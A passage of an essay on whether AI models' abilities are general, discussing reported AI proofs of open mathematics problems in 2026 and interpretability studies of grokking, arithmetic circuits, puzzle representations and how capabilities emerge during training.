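A model may have seen something very similar to a puzzle or exam question before, but it can't have memorised the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Six weeks earlier OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these include full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%.

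A model can produce a correct ConceptARC grid using the wrong rule, just as Clever Hans could tap the right number without adding. In a proof, however, the argument is itself the answer. If a computer has checked every step, as it has for 42% of the OpenAI results, the written reasoning is valid however the model came to write it.

The October results also come from most broad areas of mathematics. One limits where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Another shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. This breadth makes it harder to argue that the models are good at only one style of question. A sceptic could have argued that in August, when AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come from problems posed by Paul Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why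 the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of the October results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), so the breadth did not come from building a separate system for each field.

Brute search is another possible narrow explanation besides memory, but it probably doesn't account for most of the results. Only 78 of the 372 (21%) are counterexamples to general claims, which a computer can sometimes find by trying cases until one fails. Most of the others establish something about infinitely many cases.

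A better rival account is that the model recombines techniques it has read about. The mathematician Roman Sauer gives an example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). His favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he says could hardly be further apart. The model did not have to invent the trick, which was already in print, but it did have to recognise that the trick would help with problems that looked nothing like the ones in Sauer's papers, which is what a transfer test measures. Sauer adds that mathematicians themselves are said to have only a few tricks that they reuse. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits the papers with "clever new ideas" as well. The model may work only by recombining ideas, as crows may work only by association,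 but an ability to recombine ideas across most of mathematics is not narrow.

The list of successes is much less informative about where the ability stops. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on 372, or roughly 9%. The low rate doesn't count against the model, since mathematicians had not solved the other 91% either. But the 372 could be a fairly random sample of the 4,000, or they could be nearly all the problems that known techniques can reach. We would expect very different results on the next 4,000 depending on which is true. Finding out would require knowing which problems the model failed on and how its attempts went wrong. OpenAI has released its prompts, with a summary of the model's attempts, for only ten of the results.

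Success in mathematics is also weak evidence of ability in anything else. Kelly and colleagues begin by contrasting models that help settle famous problems with models that miscount mugs. Their 18 models do not include the unreleased one behind the October results, which may be better at interpreting pictures. But the released models solve almost all the symbolic questions and have trouble with pictures, so a claim of general ability should specify the domain. The case for such ability is now very strong in mathematical argument, but for judging what is in a picture it has to rest on tests with pictures.

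Even within mathematics, one model given one prompt may use more than one mechanism. It could contain a single method of finding proofs or hundreds of specialised methods that share a vocabulary. Either could have produced the 372 results, and either could produce a strong general factor on a leaderboard. Telling them apart requires looking inside the model.

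## Looking inside AI models and following them through training

Researchers can look inside an AI model far more easily than inside a child or a chimpanzee. They can read the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, change some of them and see whether the answer changes. They can also save copies of the model throughout its training and test each copy as often as they like without the tests teaching it anything.

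### From memorised sums to a general procedure

The clearest case is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), where Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a tiny network to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock face with 113 positions, so 100 + 50 wraps around to 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the sums it hadn't trained on rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

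To find out what had changed, Nanda and colleagues examined the finished network. Its internal numbers rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased, and from these waves they worked out the procedure:

1. Turn each input a into an angle, 2πka/113, for several values of k. This network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. Combine the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b, using the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum.
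3. Give each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for each k, and add up the scores.

The cosine reaches 1 only for the right answer. With k = 14 alone, an answer that was 8 too high would score 0.998, almost the same as the right one. If the cosines for all five values of k are added with equal weight, that answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

The waves alone did not prove that the network relied on this procedure, so Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network's errors much worse. Removing nearly everything except those five reduced its error measure by 70%.

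They then made the same kinds of removal in the network at earlier stages of training:

| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | It memorises the training sums | Low |
| 1,400–9,400 | The general procedure forms | Low |
| 9,400–14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Rises to nearly 100% |

Most of the learning did not show up in the success rate on new sums. Harris could only infer such hidden learning from his rats' behavior, but researchers could measure it directly in the network.

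The change depended on *weight decay*, a constant pressure towards smaller parameters during training. The general procedure works with smaller parameters than the memorised answers need, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never grokked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes later work in which Varma and colleagues treat grokking as a competition between a memorising *circuit* (a set of parts that together perform a task) and a general one. They correctly predicted from this that a network could also lose its general ability or acquire it only partly.

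*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a move to "principled understanding". The procedure works for every pair of numbers up to 112, including the 70% of pairs left out of training. But the network can't take larger inputs or add on a clock face of another size, so the procedure is general only within a very small domain.

### Arithmetic from many rough rules

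Language models seem to do arithmetic less neatly. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four of them, including Meta's Llama3-8B, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They used *activation patching*: they gave the model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced the output of one part with what that part had produced for another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the answer shifted. They did this for whole layers and then for individual *neurons*, which each output one number. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to explain most of the model's success.

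Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of these important neurons to at least one simple pattern. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, particular remainders or particular digits.

Rough rules can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose one neuron raises the score of every number from 150 to 180, another raises the score of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises the score of numbers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Only 158, the answer to 226 − 68, gets all three increases.

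Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points, and usually reduced it more on problems that fitted the pattern than on others. Nikankin and colleagues called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", something between memorising answers and following an algorithm. They also examined copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved during training. The heuristics accumulated gradually and were the main mechanism in every copy they tested, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. This resembles sequential generalisation more than grokking.

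Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models, including two that Nikankin's team had studied, and reached a different conclusion. They found that the models represent numbers on a kind of helix that combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. In GPT-J, they replaced the real internal state for a number with the state their helix formula predicted. The predicted state had 86% of the real state's effect on the answer. They concluded that the models add by rotation, much as Nanda's network did.

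The two accounts overlap, because a neuron that responds to even numbers is a heuristic in one and a wave with a period of 2 in the other. Researchers still disagree about whether the pieces belong to one coordinated procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, and they accept that rotation may be one method among several.

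### The same sum in digits and in words

A rule that covers only a narrow set of numbers can still work in many notations. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same problems in digits and in words. For each format, they identified the 1% of units that contributed most to the model's answers, then compared the two sets.

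| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the list for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

The overlap is the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the units for digits are also on the English list. Models with more overlap did better in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the correlation in Italian was too weak to be sure of. On individual problems, a model was almost always wrong when it made little use of its digit units. It was right more often when it used them heavily, but still not reliably.

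Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama models and found more sharing of neurons between formats. They identified the important neurons using only problems the models had solved, which may explain part of the difference. They then took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions.

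They infer that the formats share a circuit, which is in the wrong state when the model fails. The repair is weaker evidence than the 97% makes it seem, because they copied activity from later layers, where the answer is already readable, and so may have copied the answer itself. In that case all three formats share the last steps, but the failure could have started much earlier, for example when the model interpreted a word problem.

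### Puzzles grouped by operation

The rules that models wrote down for the ConceptARC puzzles were only a first clue to how they reached their answers. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of puzzles and also examined the models' internal states. They generated 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts, using programs that combine a layout, a way of selecting objects and an operation. One program might draw a box with markers around it, select whatever is inside and turn it green. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids, compared with three test grids in the original.

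The best open-weight model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%. If it had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten about 1% of the time, so its success depended on the puzzle. But in 70% of the puzzles it solved some grids and failed others. In those puzzles, it may have found a rule that worked for only some of the grids, or found the right rule and made mistakes in applying it.

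A second experiment supports the first explanation, though it used a different model. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the three examples for each puzzle, and it got 17.6% of the test grids right. When they trained it on 24 examples per puzzle, it got 77.4% of the same grids right, including all ten grids in 58.3% of the puzzles. Three examples probably fit too many narrow rules, though the larger set also gave the network more training.

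To see how the models represented the puzzles, Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen's internal state after it read the three examples. They measured how often the states for two puzzles with the same label were closer to each other than to the state for a puzzle with a different label, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Label the puzzles share | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | Small network |
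|---|---|---|
| Operation, such as recolour, remove or move | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| ConceptARC concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Way of selecting objects, such as "inside" | 57.7% | 54.8% |

Visual similarity explained little of the grouping by operation. When they compared only puzzles that looked alike, Qwen's figure fell from 73.4% to 71.6%.

This is an intermediate level of generality. Recolouring covers puzzles about inside and outside, above and below, and much else, so the models were not just storing a separate rule for each puzzle. But someone who thought mainly in terms of "inside" would put recolouring the inner objects and removing the inner objects close together, and the models mostly didn't. (Half of the 16 concepts are themselves operations, such as copying, so the figure for concepts probably overstates how well the models grouped spatial ideas.)

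The models may still represent "inside" in some form. In a map of the small network's representations, puzzles about extending the edges of objects formed one cluster, and within it the puzzles about inside and outside formed separate groups. Infants' knowledge of height similarly applied at first within one kind of event. Measuring distances between puzzles can't show whether a model has one idea of "inside" that it uses with every operation or a separate version for each.

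### What an intervention can establish

Mondorf and colleagues point out that they have not shown that the models *use* this structure. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the hand doesn't use the age for anything. Similarly, information may be readable from a model's internal state without affecting the answer.

An intervention can test this. Mondorf and colleagues suggest shifting a puzzle's representation towards a cluster to see whether the model tends to perform the operation that matches that cluster. The same approach could test for a single idea of "inside". A researcher could take the difference between the model's representations of "inside" and "outside" in recolouring puzzles, add it to the model's state during a removal puzzle, and see whether the model removes different objects. A change in the expected direction would be good evidence that recolouring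 and removal share the idea.

A model may have been using a part even if removing it does no harm, because other parts can compensate. This is partly why removing a single heuristic in Nikankin's study left most of the model's accuracy intact. If removal does cause harm, it may have put the network into a state that never normally occurs. It helps to replace the missing activity with an average, as Naganna and colleagues did, and to check whether the part that remains is enough on its own, as Nanda and colleagues did. Patching can also show that a state affects the answer without explaining how the model produced that state, which is why the trigonometric account of addition is still incomplete.

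### The training record

Copies of a model saved during training make microgenetic analysis possible on a scale that no study of children could match. Siegler and Jenkins could observe each child's discovery only once, but an AI researcher can return to the copy saved just before a change, or repeat the whole training from a different random starting point.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside the Pythia models and followed them through training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size and 154 copies of the model saved during each run. In one task, the model was given the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the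 next, at a time that varied from run to run. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did.

They then gave the copy from just before the jump some of the later copy's *attention patterns*, which determine what earlier text the model draws on. This recovered most of the missing ability. The earlier copy could already do much of what the task required, although its score did not reflect this.

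The jumps may also look sharper than they were, because most of the saved copies of the models were 1,000 training steps apart. A jump can also follow a build-up that doesn't show in test results. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) followed copying in five sets of Pythia models. At one stage the models showed almost no ability to copy, but an attention pattern that copying depends on had already grown to about ten times its starting strength. Copying had jumped by the next stage.

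#### Whether skills arrive one at a time

Baherwani and colleagues also trained a small network to produce 16 outputs, each of which depended on whether three particular inputs added up to an odd or an even number. The network's error fell in steps, and the step they examined closely came from learning the rule for a single output. The network learned the rules in different orders when it was trained from different starting points. This is a nearly pure example of sequential generalisation, although the task encouraged it because the network had to find a separate set of three inputs for each output.

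Different language models tend to gain abilities in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested about 20 copies of each of several models, saved during training, on 91 tasks, such as changing "run" to "running", putting a word in capitals, or doing both. They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The average correlation between two models' orders was 0.81, over 45 pairs. The orders agreed much less when the threshold was a set share of each model's own best score.

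In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task appeared no earlier than the simpler tasks it combined. In the other 22, it appeared before at least one of them, so the simpler tasks, as tested, were not always prerequisites. A shared order might also arise because some tasks are easier or more common in the training text, without one skill depending on another.

What seems like one ability can have parts that a model learns at different times. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports that models learned to continue a previously seen sequence before they learned to restart it correctly. Not all skills appear suddenly. In *In-Context Algebra* (2025), small models abruptly learned to copy facts, but later mechanisms emerged more gradually.

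#### Jumps inside a smooth curve

Averaging over examples can hide jumps in learning, just as averaging over learners can. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such jumps in a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. They first grouped the digits of the answers by how the model's error on each fell during training. The groups corresponded fairly well to the digits' positions (units, tens and so on), but not to whether the digits involved a carry. Even in the group that best matched carrying, only 51% of the digits involved one.

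Several skills can contribute to one digit, so the researchers next split each fall in error by the direction in which the model's parameters had moved. After this split, carries made up 97% of the best group. About 36% of the groups also showed a jump after the overall error curve had flattened, while no group had before the split.

One group was 90% carries and included carries in every digit position. The model therefore seems to have improved at carrying in several places at about the same time, as it would if carrying were one skill. It improved at the individual digits at different times. The same small model could have both a shared skill and several position-specific ones, and neither would have been visible in its total error.

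### From one model or task to another

Even very small networks can solve the same problem in different ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention that some one-layer networks do modular addition by a method called "Pizza", while Nanda's method is called "Clock". A mechanism may also matter less on a related task. When GPT-J multiplied by 1.5, the share of the real state's effect that the helix reproduced fell to 66%. Models that read numbers one digit at a time must need another method to combine the digits.

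Results can also depend on a model's size. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that Anthropic's Haiku model shares more than twice the proportion of its internal features between languages as a smaller model does. If larger models generally share more, studies of small ones will tend to underestimate how general the largest are. But this is uncertain, because a model could share features between languages without using one method for many kinds of problem. The open models in these studies are also much weaker than the unreleased model behind the October proofs, and outside researchers can't yet examine that model in this way.
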